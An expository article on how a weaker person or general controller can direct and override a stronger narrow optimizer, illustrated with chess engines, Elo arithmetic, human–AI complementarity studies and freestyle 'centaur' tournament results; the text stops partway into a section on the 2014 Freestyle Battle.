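# Overseeing a superhuman narrow optimizer through a weaker general controller

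## What does it mean to direct a narrow system that is better than you at its task?

A chess engine is a program that searches chess positions, scores them and recommends moves. The strongest engines play far above human level. According to the FAQ of Stockfish, a leading free engine, nobody can properly measure the gap, because a person would have to play long enough to get at least a handful of draws and wins. People still decide which positions an engine examines and for how long, and they can ignore its recommendations. The same arrangement exists wherever a person or a general-purpose AI model directs software that does one job much better than they could. Some proposals for making AI safer would use this arrangement by keeping the most capable systems narrow and letting a less capable person or model decide how to use them.

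In a game whose rules allow engines, a club player with the white pieces might reach the Berlin Defence, a standard opening, after three moves each and ask Stockfish for its three best moves. Erhard Henkes posted output for this position in *Interpeting Chess Engine Analysis*, a 2026 thread on the TalkChess forum. After seven and a half minutes and almost 700 million positions, Stockfish ranked castling first, with a score of +0.23, and another move second, with at least +0.14. It estimated that castling would lead to 19 wins, 980 draws and 1 loss per thousand games, and the second move to 12 wins, 986 draws and 2 losses.

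The obvious choice is to castle, but the player could also ask for a longer analysis of the second move on the list, or ignore the list and play a line they know well. No club player can refute the ranking by calculation.

In this example, Stockfish is the narrow system, or narrow optimizer, which means it searches for the best output by one fixed measure in one domain. The club player is the controller, the person or general AI model that sets the narrow system's task, directs it and decides what to do with its outputs. "Weaker" means weaker at the task. The player knows many things that the engine doesn't use in its calculation, such as who the opponent is and how the tournament stands.

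### The controller's three jobs

A controller chooses the goal, steers the search, and accepts or overrides the output. A person can be good at one of these tasks and very bad at another.

Even in chess, where everyone wants to win, choosing the goal is not quite trivial. An engine's score used to measure an advantage in pawns, but Stockfish now scales it so that +1.0 corresponds to a 50% chance of winning and 0.0 to a nearly certain draw. Those chances come from games Stockfish played against itself, with a minute on the clock and a little extra time per move. The club player faces a different opponent, perhaps someone with a slow computer who trusts it too little or too much. If the player needs a full point to take first prize, a move that draws 98 games in a hundred is a poor choice even if the engine ranks it first, and a riskier move with a slightly lower score may be better. Someone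 has to take the prize into account, because the engine's score doesn't.

Steering means telling the narrow system what to examine while leaving the scoring to it. Chess engines accept fairly precise instructions of this kind. The reference article *Universal Chess Interface* lists commands that let a user set up any position, restrict the search to particular moves, and limit its depth, its time or the number of positions it visits. A player who suspects that the engine has neglected a move can have it search that move alone and then compare the scores.

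Overriding goes further, because the controller replaces the narrow system's output with their own choice. Dominik Klein's *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes a 2008 game in which this would have helped. The engine Rybka had more material than the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura in a completely blocked position. Because of the extra material, it avoided a draw by repetition, eventually made a bad move to do so, and lost. A human partner allowed to accept the repetition would have saved half a point.

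Chess engines have since become much stronger, and a human partner is less likely to improve on their moves. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of chess research, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) call human intervention an "asymmetric error channel" once the machine is far better at the decision in question, because the person has fewer and fewer chances to improve a choice but just as many to spoil it. They apply this only to individual moves, and think that setting objectives, selecting tools and handling exceptions can stay valuable after overriding moves no longer is. Whether a weaker judge can still gain by overriding depends on more than the difference in strength, but a large difference makes it less likely.

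### How an engine arrives at a move

An engine combines search with evaluation. It plays out possible moves and replies, scores each position where it stops, and works back from those scores to choose a move.

Klein demonstrates working backward, which programmers call minimax, on a toy endgame with three pawns a side. A position counts 10 if White wins and 0 if Black does. White has four moves. If White pushes the left pawn, all three of Black's replies lead to positions worth 10, so the push is worth 10. If White captures with the right pawn, both of Black's replies lead to 0. Minimax takes the lowest value wherever Black moves and the highest wherever White moves, so White pushes the left pawn.

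Much of this work is unnecessary. If White has found a move worth 10, and one Black reply to another move brings that move's value down to 0, Black's other replies to it cannot change White's decision, so the engine can skip them. This shortcut, called alpha-beta search, gives the same answer as minimax with less computation. In Klein's test position, at a depth of three half-moves (a half-move is one move by one side), it cut the number of positions visited from 46,828 to 9,050.

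Even so, according to the Stockfish FAQ, a complete search can reach a depth of only about eight half-moves, maybe ten. Stockfish reaches nominal depths of 40 or 50 by searching selectively. It drops unpromising branches, searches doubtful ones less deeply, and follows checks and other forcing moves further than the rest. At depth 50, version 15.1 considered on average about 1.5 moves per half-move, out of the 20 to 40 that the rules usually allow. So a reported depth of 39, as in the Berlin Defence output, does not mean that the engine examined everything 39 half-moves ahead. According to the FAQ, Stockfish misses some short checkmates until it reaches high depths, while a plain minimax search would find them earlier. This gives a controller a practical reason to steer, since a move that the search dropped may be worth examining again.

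Every search also has a horizon, the depth beyond which an engine does not calculate the consequences of a move. Suppose an engine searches six half-moves ahead and finds that it loses its queen on the sixth. If giving up a rook first delays that loss to the eighth half-move, the search no longer reaches it. The engine then gives up the rook to save the queen and ends up losing both. Engines reduce this problem by searching past the limit while captures are still in progress and evaluating only once the position has calmed down, but this extends the horizon rather than removing it.

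The number at the end of each line comes from the evaluation, which has changed completely within a few years. For decades programmers wrote it by hand. Klein's simple version gives a pawn 100 points, a knight 310, a bishop 320, a rook 500 and a queen 900, then adjusts for the square, so that a knight on e4, in the centre, gets another 20. Without search, the result can be absurd. In one position where White can checkmate at once, it puts White 55 points behind because Black's pieces are nearer the centre. Serious engines had far more terms, such as king safety and open files, but a person could still read the list and see what each term contributed.

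In August 2020 the Stockfish developers added a small neural network that computes the value from basic inputs instead, trained on the evaluations of millions of positions. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a test of 60,000 fast games in which the new version won 24,193 and lost 8,543 against the old. The developers removed the hand-written evaluation altogether in version 16.1, in 2024. By version 19, in 2026, they were training on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from another engine, Leela. Stockfish has become stronger with each step, but there is no longer a list of reasons behind the score for the controller to consult.

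### Elo ratings and the price of a second opinion

Chess measures playing strength in Elo ratings. The gap between two ratings predicts the score in a match, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

The formula gives 0.5 when the ratings are equal and 1/(1 + 10⁻¹), or about 0.91, when A is ahead by 400 points. A score of 0.91 could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in a hundred games, or 82 wins and 18 draws; the formula does not distinguish them. It can also be used to calculate a rating difference from results. In the 2020 test of the neural network, the new version scored 0.63 per game, which corresponds to a lead of about 93 points.

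Only the gap between two chess ratings is meaningful, and only within a group of players who have played each other, so the rating of more than 4,000 that some lists gave Stockfish 15.1 is not on the same scale as a club player's 1,600. Draws also compress the gaps. In an example from the Stockfish FAQ, a convincing match victory with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws gives a lead of only about 60 points. Testers therefore often start engines from lopsided openings, which produce fewer draws and larger rating differences.

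Elo can also measure how much steering weakens the engine. A controller who wants to choose among moves must ask for several, and the engine then divides its time among them. *Useful data*, a page of measurements from the Stockfish project, reports that in fast games the engine loses about 97 points when it shows two lines instead of one, 157 with three and 235 with five. By the Elo formula, an engine showing three lines would score only about 0.29 per game against the same engine showing one. The loss comes from the time limit, because when the testers fixed the depth at 18 half-moves and gave the engine ample time, extra lines made it stronger, by 46 points with two lines and 64 with five. So a player with days to think can probably ask for several lines without weakening the engine, but a player with two minutes should ask for one move and play it.

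### Two ways to count the gain

Did the club player do well to use the engine? The answer depends on the comparison. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two, which Ciancarini and Pareschi write out as formulas. Let P(X) be the performance of X on some measure, H the human, A the artificial system and H+A the two together. Then

augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

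synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}.

Augmentation is how much the combination outperforms the controller alone, and synergy is how much it outperforms the better of the two parts. The two can differ widely. Suppose the player alone would average 0.20 per game against a certain field, the engine alone 0.80, and the player with the engine 0.70. Augmentation is then +0.50, a large improvement for the player. Synergy is −0.10 because the player lowered the engine's score, and the player would have done better to copy the engine's moves.

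The pattern is common outside chess. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. Augmentation, the gain over people alone, was 14 percentage points, and synergy, the gain over the better of the two alone, was minus 4. The experiments they collected also showed positive augmentation and negative synergy on average, and their update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same.

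Which measure matters depends on whether the controller is optional. If the only aim is to win chess games and the engine could play alone, negative synergy is a reason to let it. Where law, ethics or safety requires somebody in charge, the engine cannot be used alone. Augmentation then measures how much the tool helps that person, and negative synergy measures how much performance is lost by keeping them in charge.

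Both formulas also take the performance measure as given, so they don't count the value of picking the right goal, which in some settings may be the most useful thing a controller does. The evidence behind the averages is also mostly about one job. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined in 2024, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. Hardly any of the experiments divided the work in advance.

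### Understanding, verifying and improving

People often talk about whether a human "can follow" a stronger system, which could mean that the human can understand its output, verify it, or improve it. Understanding an output means grasping why it is good, while verifying it means establishing that it is good without relying on trust in the system. Improving it means ending up with something better. A controller may have one of these abilities without the others.

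A club player can verify a short forced checkmate without understanding how anyone would find it. If an engine finds a mate in two, the player can go through every legal reply and confirm that each one loses, which takes only patience and the rules of chess. In other cases the player understands a move but cannot verify that it is best. Suppose the engine scores castling at +0.23 and another move at +0.14 in the Berlin Defence. The player knows that castling brings the king to safety, but cannot verify that it is better by nine hundredths of a point.

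A person's understanding of the system can also be wrong. Stockfish supplies only scores and moves. Labels such as "blunder" come from the websites that display its output, and any explanation of why a move is good or bad must come from someone else. Ciancarini and Pareschi distinguish whether a system can produce an explanation, whether that explanation is correct, and whether it reflects how the system reached its decision. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, had to supply his own explanations in his 1997 match against IBM's computer Deep Blue. As Klein retells the story, Kasparov and his team puzzled over a rook move in the first game and concluded that the machine must have calculated a checkmate twenty or more moves ahead. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who helped build Deep Blue, attributed the move to a bug. In the second game Kasparov underestimated it. When Deep Blue passed up a chance to win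 a pawn and played a quiet bishop move instead, he suspected that a human had intervened. He later withdrew the charge and apologized.

Klein's own check of that bishop move is a small example of improvement without understanding. He gave the position to Rebel 8, a 1996 program, on a modern computer. Rebel's first choice was to take the pawn, and the bishop move was not among its four best lines. Klein let it run, and after a few hours it switched to the bishop move. He improved the output by giving the program more time, without contributing any chess insight.

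A person can spot a fault without being able to explain it. Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, who wrote the chess engine Shredder, once asked a strong player what was wrong with a bad positional move his program had made, hoping to turn the answer into code. The player told him, "Nah, you just don't play like that".

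## When can a weaker judge improve on a stronger system's choices?

A strong player may feel that an engine's move is wrong without being able to say why. Whether to act on that feeling depends on how often it is right, how often it is a false alarm, and how good the engine already is. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people advised by a more accurate system can improve their results simply by always following it. To justify their role by performance, a controller therefore has to get better results than they would by accepting every move.

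### The break-even condition

Suppose the system makes a wrong choice with probability e. When it does, the controller replaces that choice with a better one with probability h and gains G. When the system is right, the controller replaces its choice with a worse one with probability f and loses L. On average the controller then adds e·h·G − (1 − e)·f·L per decision, so overriding helps only if

e·h·G > (1 − e)·f·L.

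Suppose a controller repairs a quarter of the system's errors and spoils one in a hundred of its good choices, so h = 0.25 and f = 0.01, and let G = L = 1. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, then in a thousand decisions the controller repairs 25 errors and spoils 9 good choices, a gain of 0.016 per decision. If the system is wrong 2% of the time, the same controller repairs 5 errors and spoils almost 10 good choices, a loss of about 0.005 per decision. The controller is as perceptive as before, but there are fewer errors to repair and more good choices to spoil. This controller breaks even when the system's error rate is about 3.8%.

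When the stakes are equal, the condition is that more than half of the overrides are right. In the example, 74% are right with the weaker system and 34% with the stronger one. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a version of this for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the algorithm is more accurate than the person, and the final decision differs from the algorithm's only where the two disagree. Then the combination is more accurate than either exactly when the algorithm is wrong in most of the cases where the person overrules it.

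Their paper also gives counts from seven medical studies, from which one can calculate e, h and f. Clinicians first judged each case alone, then saw the answer of a real or simulated AI, and then made a final decision. In a study of possible gastrointestinal bleeding, with about 5,100 decisions, the AI was wrong 17% of the time. The clinicians' final answer was right in 49% of those cases, but it was wrong in 16% of the cases that the AI had got right, so their accuracy was 5.6 percentage points lower than the AI's alone. With that h and f, they could have improved only on an AI that was wrong more than a quarter of the time.

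Endoscopists who diagnosed colorectal lesions corrected fewer of their AI's errors, 42%, but replaced only 5.5% of its right answers with wrong ones. Since that AI was wrong 27% of the time, they raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points over the AI alone. But these endoscopists were already slightly more accurate than the AI, as were the clinicians in the other two studies where clinician and AI together beat either alone. In all four studies where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, the clinicians made its results worse.

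Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong algorithm erodes people's efforts to correct it. The counts in the bleeding study suggest almost the opposite, that clinicians overruled the AI too readily. Their final answer was wrong in 702 cases where the AI was right, and in 649 of these they had kept the wrong answer they first reached on their own.

The sizes of the gains and losses can matter more than how often the system errs. If a mistaken override loses one unit and repairing an error gains ten, the controller in the example adds about 0.04 units per decision even to the system that is wrong only 2% of the time. Someone who can stop a dangerous action by causing a short delay may be in this position. A chess player overriding a strong engine usually isn't, because the engine's errors tend to be small and the player's blunder can lose a drawn game.

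### What a second opinion is worth

Overriding is all or nothing. When the output is a number, such as a player's expected score from a position, the controller can instead mix their own estimate with the system's. Let σ_S be the typical size (standard deviation) of the system's error, σ_C that of the controller's, and ρ the correlation between the two errors. The best weight for the controller's estimate is

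w = (σ_S² − ρσ_Sσ_C) / (σ_S² + σ_C² − 2ρσ_Sσ_C),

and the system's estimate gets the rest. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, credits Bates and Granger with introducing such weights to forecasting in 1969, and physicists use the same formula to combine measurements. It assumes that neither estimate is consistently too high or too low, and, as *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) spells out, that the cost of an error grows with its square.

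Suppose the system's errors have a spread of 1 and the controller's a spread of 3. The formula then gives these results:

| Correlation of errors | Controller's weight | Error spread of the best mix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | −0.13 | 0.95 |

If the controller's errors are independent of the system's and have three times the spread, the best weighted average gives the controller's estimate a weight of 0.1. This cuts the error spread by about 5% compared with using the system alone, but the gain is easy to lose. Any weight above 0.2 makes the combined estimate worse than the system's own, and a plain average of the two has 1.58 times the system's error spread.

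The assumption that the errors are independent is also generous, because a player who has learned chess partly from engines will probably share some of their misjudgements. At a correlation of 0.2, most of the gain disappears, and at 1/3, the ratio of the two spreads, the controller's estimate adds nothing.

Beyond that point the best weight on the controller's estimate is negative, which means moving the system's estimate away from the controller's. This can help because the controller tends to exaggerate the errors they share, so the gap between their estimates is a clue to the system's mistake. So a bad judge can, in principle, be useful again. But Lista (2016), in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*, warns that the result depends strongly on the correlation in this range. Few controllers will know their correlation with the system accurately enough to use this method.

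Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, tested how correlated errors affect combined judgments. In their study, 145 people and five neural networks sorted 4,800 noisy photographs into 16 categories, and a statistical model combined the answers in pairs. The people's errors were less correlated with the networks' (about 0.4) than with other people's (about 0.7), so a mixed pair could beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks, even when one member was weaker. This worked only within a fairly narrow range of accuracy differences. By their calculation, the range would be wider if people's and networks' errors were uncorrelated, but it would still have limits.

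A fixed weight also wastes information, because a controller is more confident in some judgements than in others. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked neuroscientists and three versions of the language model Llama 2 to tell a study's real abstract from a version with altered results. The models were somewhat more accurate than the neuroscientists, but adding a human still improved every team of models when a regression weighted each answer by confidence. Without the confidence ratings, the improvement was no longer reliable. The researchers deliberately avoided the strongest models, reasoning that a human may have nothing to add to a vastly superior teammate.

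In both experiments, a formula made the final decision. People who were less accurate than the machine still supplied useful information without needing to know when to overrule it. A controller who makes the final decision must also know when to overrule the machine.

### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl made the classic argument for overriding a statistical prediction in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Even if the equation is excellent, anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore it.

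The person in this story has a nearly decisive fact that the equation lacks, though they are no better at predicting cinema visits in general. In terms of the break-even condition, the fact identifies a small class of cases in which the equation's error rate e is close to 1. If the controller overrides only in those cases, it will spoil hardly any right answers, even though the equation is nearly always better in other cases.

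To decide whether to override the system, the controller needs to know something about the case at hand as well as the system's average error rate. A system that is wrong in 2% of all cases may be wrong in half the cases in some recognisable group. Campagner and colleagues cite a related theorem by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, which shows that a rule that uses only the two parties' overall accuracy generally cannot produce a combination better than both.

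The controller can mistake almost anything for a broken leg. A doctor may find that a patient "seems different", or a chess player may feel that a position calls for a bold move. If such impressions are only loosely connected with the system's errors, acting on them raises f more than h. A good exception is a fact that the controller can check, that strongly affects the answer, and that is missing from the system's inputs. Once someone adds that fact to the inputs, the controller no longer has an advantage.

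In chess, a weaker judge rarely knows a relevant fact about the board that the engine lacks, because the engine receives the whole position. The engine mostly lacks knowledge of the opponent and the tournament. Engines have also misjudged some types of position, such as the blocked one in which Rybka lost to Nakamura. A judge who knows about such a type can use that knowledge in the same way as a fact the engine lacks, as long as the engine still has the weakness.

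### Why a bad suggestion can be harmless

A controller who suspects a better move can steer the engine to examine it, then play whichever move the engine scores higher. If the suggestion is bad and the engine recognises this, the only loss is the time it took to check.

If the controller suggests choices instead of overriding the engine, spoiled choices drop out of the calculation. Let r be the chance that the engine rates a good suggestion as good, and c the loss from the time taken. The controller now adds e·h·r·G − c per decision. Before subtracting c, the person who lost 0.005 per decision by overriding the system with a 2% error rate would gain 0.005 by suggesting the same choices, if the engine rated every good one as good. If it did so for only half of them, the gain would be 0.0025. The person no longer needs to know when they are right, and only has to think occasionally of something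 good that the engine's selective search has dropped.

Analyzing extra lines takes time and weakens an engine in fast games, so a controller in those games can easily lose more strength by checking ideas than the ideas add.

Steering also can't correct an error in the system's evaluation that a deeper search doesn't expose. Only an override can help there. If someone had suggested the draw by repetition to Rybka, for example, the engine would presumably have rejected it again.

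The engine may also make the opposite error and accept a bad suggestion. Every score is the true value of a move plus some error, so choosing the highest score favours moves that were scored too high. Suppose the engine's own move is truly 0.30 better than a suggested alternative, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.20. The alternative will then get the higher score about 14% of the time. If the controller suggests ten such moves, the chance that at least one of them gets the top score is about 51%. In practice, the errors for moves in the same position are probably correlated, which makes such reversals rarer, but each extra candidate still raises the chance of one. A controller who keeps proposing moves until one gets a high score is therefore partly selecting for errors in the engine's scoring.

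### A simple planner around a chess engine

Gundawar, Li and Bertsekas (2024), in *Superior Computer Chess with Model Predictive Control, Reinforcement Learning, and Rollout*, built MPC-MC, a controller with almost no chess knowledge beyond the rules. It uses two unmodified chess engines, which can both be copies of Stockfish. For each legal move, one engine, the "nominal opponent", chooses a reply, and the other, the evaluator, scores the resulting position. MPC-MC then plays the move with the best score.

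The outer program makes the engine examine each legal first move in turn, including those that a selective search would have dropped early. It adds no judgement of its own about positions.

The authors played it against the engine it was built from. In some matches it could predict the opponent's replies exactly, and in others only approximately. They also tried a "fortified" version, which compares the planner's move with the evaluator's own first choice and plays the latter if the evaluator scores it higher. With Stockfish in every role, MPC-MC scored as follows, with its own points first:

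| Time limit of the engines | Exact prediction | Exact, fortified | Approximate prediction | Approximate, fortified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 7.5–2.5 | 8–2 | 8–2 | 7–3 |
| 2 seconds | 5–5 | 5.5–4.5 | 5.5–4.5 | 6.5–3.5 |
| 5 seconds | 5–5 | 5.5–4.5 | 10–10 | 10.5–9.5 |

MPC-MC did not lose any of these games. With Komodo Dragon, a somewhat weaker engine, in every role, it won by 8.5–1.5 at half a second and by 6.5–3.5 at five seconds when it could predict the replies exactly. The gain shrinks as the underlying engine gets stronger, as expected, since there are fewer errors to repair. At five seconds, the fortified version's advantage over Stockfish was one win in ten games and one in twenty, which could easily be chance.

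The improvement also required much more computation. If a position has m legal moves, MPC-MC needs about 2m engine searches to choose one, or about 60 when there are 30 legal moves. With enough parallel processors, these searches can take about as long as two, but the total computation stays the same. The opponent received only the computing resources that MPC-MC used to evaluate a single move. The matches therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from the planner and how much came from the extra computation.

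Gundawar and colleagues think the improvement comes from examining every first move. As evidence, they report that a simpler version, which has no nominal opponent and only scores the position after each legal move, still beat Stockfish 6.5–3.5 at half a second. They doubt that another half-move of depth could explain this, because engines already look more than 20 half-moves ahead. That is plausible, but a better test would be a match in which Stockfish had the same total computation and could allocate it freely.

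In rare cases, the nominal opponent overlooks the best reply to a terrible move. The evaluator then scores the resulting position too highly, and MPC-MC plays the move because of that error. The MPC-MC paper warns that such choices can be "catastrophic" and recommends a nominal opponent at least as strong as the real one. Fortification gives some protection by comparing the planner's move with the engine's own.

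### Is intervention an "asymmetric error channel"?

The break-even condition lets us check Ciancarini and Pareschi's claim that human intervention becomes an "asymmetric error channel" once the machine is far superior. They offer this as an interpretation of chess history and did not measure it. The chances to improve a choice correspond to e·h, and the chances to spoil one to (1 − e)·f. As e approaches zero, the first term vanishes and the second approaches f. A controller who keeps overriding as before will eventually do only harm, so the claim holds for that controller.

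This assumes that f stays the same, but a sensible controller overrides less often as the system improves. With h at 0.25 and equal stakes, overrides at least break even at a system error rate of 2% if they spoil no more than about one good choice in 200. At an error rate of 0.1%, the limit is one in 4,000. A chess player overseeing an engine for 40 moves a game could then make only one harmful override in a hundred games, and would still have to repair a quarter of the engine's mistakes. Those mistakes are also likely to be harder to see than the ones earlier engines made, so h will probably fall too, unless the controller has information that the engine lacks.

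The mixing formula supports a milder conclusion, that a much weaker controller's opinion is nearly worthless but not harmful in itself. As the system improves, the best weight for a controller with independent errors shrinks towards zero, but using that weight never makes the result worse. If the controller's errors are ten times as large as the system's, the best weight is about 1% and reduces the error by half a percent. The opinion does harm when it is given too much weight, as in an override, which ignores the system's choice entirely.

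Ciancarini and Pareschi also describe a "dynamic complementarity boundary" between tasks where a combination beats its stronger part and tasks where the stronger part does at least as well alone. They expect this boundary to move with the two parts' relative skill and with how work and authority are divided between them. For overriding, the boundary lies at the break-even error rate, f·L / (h·G + f·L). A controller who submits ideas for the engine to test can stay useful well past that point, as long as the engine misses good moves that it would rate highly if given them to evaluate.

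## Did teams of people and chess engines beat engines playing alone?

From 1998 until about 2017, organisers held chess tournaments in which players could consult engines during the game. Chess players call a person or team that plays with engines and makes the final choice of move a centaur. Engines also played alone in many of these tournaments, so the results can help show whether the people added anything. But nobody designed the tournaments as experiments, and the entrants differed in much more than whether a person was involved.

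### León, 1998

Kasparov proposed pairing players with engines after he lost to Deep Blue. In June 1998, in León, Spain, he played six games against the grandmaster Veselin Topalov, with an hour per player per game. Both used the engine Fritz 5 on equally fast computers, and in two of the games they could also search a large database of old games. The match ended 3–3.

A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in an ordinary match. According to *Centaurs of vibe coding*, an essay on AI-assisted programming, Kasparov explained the difference by saying that the machine had "nullified" his advantage in calculating tactics. That is plausible, since Fritz would warn either player of a blunder, but six games are weak evidence for it. León held more such events until 2002, and Viswanathan Anand won three in a row. Both sides were always grandmasters with engines, so the León events don't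 show how an engine would have done alone.

### Two amateurs win in 2005

Freestyle chess dropped most of the León rules. Entrants played from home over the internet, with any computers, books and helpers they liked. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi and the German magazine Computer-Schach und Spiele held eight of these tournaments, the PAL/CSS series, between 2005 and 2008.

In the first tournament, 48 entrants played a qualifier, and the best eleven joined titled players and computer teams in an eight-round main event with 43 entrants. Eight of those 43 went on to four-game knockout matches, with an hour per player plus 15 seconds a move. The winner received $10,000.

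The favourite was Hydra, a chess machine that the PAL Group was developing. IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* describes a version from about that time that linked 64 computers. The group entered two smaller ones, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). A 16-processor Hydra playing without human involvement scored 3.5 out of 8, and a 32-processor Hydra with a person who could intervene scored 4. Neither reached the knockout stage. Comparing the two is close to a direct test of adding a person, but the second machine also had twice the processors and a new version of the program, which the team had installed two days earlier and not fully tested. Any of these differences, or chance, could explain the extra half point.

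An unknown entry called ZackS won the qualifier with 6 out of 7 and the main event with 6.5 out of 8, both times a full point ahead of the field. In the final it beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had help from a colleague rated over 2600, by 2.5–1.5. ZackS turned out to be two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton (US rating 1685) and Zackary Stephen (just under 1400), using three ordinary PCs. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that some people suspected secret help from a top player, perhaps Kasparov. Kasparov denied involvement and said the rules would have allowed it.

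The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked up to three candidate moves, from their own experience or because the engines agreed on them. The two then analysed different lines, and when one found something strong, they compared it across engines, mainly Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They credited their success to opening preparation, knowing how each engine judged certain positions, and seeing past the engines' search horizon. In very complex positions, they sometimes ran out of time to find an answer.

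Three of the four games in the final were draws. ZackS won the other with an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of games in the Playchess server's engine room. At move 23 the team rejected the move that almost every engine ranked first, because they thought another would make Dobrov's plan in the centre more awkward. A few moves later Fritz still rated Dobrov's position slightly better. The override may have helped ZackS win, but the engines' move may have won as well.

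ZackS was very probably better than most of the field. Its result in the main event could have been luck, because if all 43 entrants were equally strong and drew 40% of their games, somebody would score 6.5 or more out of 8 in slightly over half of all such tournaments. But ZackS also scored 6 out of 7 in the qualifier, and luck is a much less likely explanation for both results together. We can't tell from one tournament why the team was better, or whether another pair of amateurs could have done the same.

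### Was it the process?

Kasparov generalized from this victory in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, a February 2010 essay in The New York Review of Books. He wrote that a weak human with a machine and a good process was better than either a strong computer alone or a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

The evidence for the first comparison is limited because the 16-processor Hydra, a strong computer playing alone, played only eight games in the main event. If Hydra were good enough to average 5 points out of 8 against this field, with 40% of its games drawn, it would still score 3.5 or less about 12% of the time. An entry that used Hydra won the second tournament, in 2006.

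ZackS beat grandmasters who had computers, but the other three semi-finalists were all grandmasters, so being good at chess was not a handicap. Konstantin Orfenov, who finished 27th, told ChessBase he had learned from the tournament that a grandmaster with an engine is a "killer combination" against an engine alone.

Stephen and Cramton were weak chess players but very experienced controllers. Stephen said that he had played more than 10,000 engine games on the Playchess server, probably far more than most of the grandmasters had. Nobody compared their process with anyone else's, and ChessBase found that most of the other quarter-finalists didn't want to reveal their methods.

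A more cautious reading is that skill with engines could make up for a large deficit in skill at chess. Some later winners fit it, such as Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka and won two of the eight tournaments. Testing this reading properly requires data on many players, which Krakowski, Luger and Raisch have since analysed.

### Nickel against Hydra

Also in 2005, Arno Nickel, a German grandmaster of correspondence chess, played Hydra with days for each move and his own engines to consult. He won two games and drew a third.

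This is an impressive score against a machine that many people considered the best in the world. Still, if two equal players draw half of their games, each has about an 11% chance of scoring at least 2.5 out of three. The slow pace also suited Nickel, who had time to let his engines examine many ideas.

Nickel later organised freestyle events. In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, Nickel (2014) looked back on the PAL/CSS tournaments and answered "yes, but..." to the question of whether centaurs were better than engines. The results favoured the centaurs, but more clearly in all-play-all events, where they could prepare for each opponent, than in events with pairings announced at short notice. Engines drew many games, especially with White.

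### Judging the moves instead of the results

A few dozen results depend heavily on luck, but each game contains dozens of moves. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, used the moves to compare freestyle teams with engines. *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) used the engine Rybka 3 to evaluate all the reasonable moves in every position, and a statistical model to convert the quality of the players' moves into an estimated Elo rating.

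The freestyle games came from the finals of the fifth, sixth and eighth PAL/CSS tournaments. The researchers compared them with games between seven of the strongest engines of the same period and games from a 2013 engine championship.

| Games | Estimated rating, all moves | Estimated rating, up to move 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Freestyle finals, 2007–08 (129 games) | 3106 | 3112 |
| Engines alone, 2007–08 (84 games) | 2985 | 3056 |
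| Engines alone, 2013 (90 games) | 3083 | 3096 |

The freestyle finalists had an estimated rating 121 points above that of the engines of their own time, or an expected score of 0.67. But the engines played much longer games, and their estimated rating is higher without the late moves. The gap up to move 60 is 56 points, or an expected score of 0.58. This gap is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be pure chance. The remaining lead over the engines of 2013 is well within the margin of error.

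The samples are not quite alike, however. The finalists were the best of a larger field and could use several computers, while each engine ran on one core of an ordinary PC but had more time, two hours for the first 40 moves. Rybka 3's evaluations may also be biased toward the freestyle teams, because many of them used earlier versions of Rybka.

Regan pointed out this last problem himself, and repeated an older, larger comparison using Stockfish 4 to evaluate the moves. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he ranked 850 performances from all eight PAL/CSS tournaments together with 849 by engines from the same years. A performance usually means one player's games in one event. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places when he ranked performances by how often players chose Stockfish's first-choice move, but they did not quite match the engines on average error size.

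Part of the freestyle teams' high agreement with Stockfish comes from the kind of positions they reached. Regan and colleagues found that these positions were more often forcing than those in the engine games, meaning that one move was clearly better than the rest. According to their model, a player rated about 3050 would play Stockfish's first choice 65% of the time in the freestyle finals and 59.5% of the time in the engine games. Average error is probably the better measure, and it shows no advantage for the freestyle entrants as a whole.

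The two studies can both be right, because the larger one covers every entrant with enough moves, including weak teams and engines that played alone. The best teams of 2007 and 2008 may well have been better than the engines, though the average team wasn't. Regan adds that Stockfish rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, much less than the players did. He argues that it can still detect differences in overall quality, even if it misjudges many individual moves.

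### The Freestyle Battle of 2014

The most direct comparison comes from the Freestyle Battle, which Nickel directed on the InfinityChess server from February to April 2014. Thirty invited players each played all the others for $20,000 in prizes, and they could use any hardware and software. Each player had 90 minutes per game plus 15 seconds a move.

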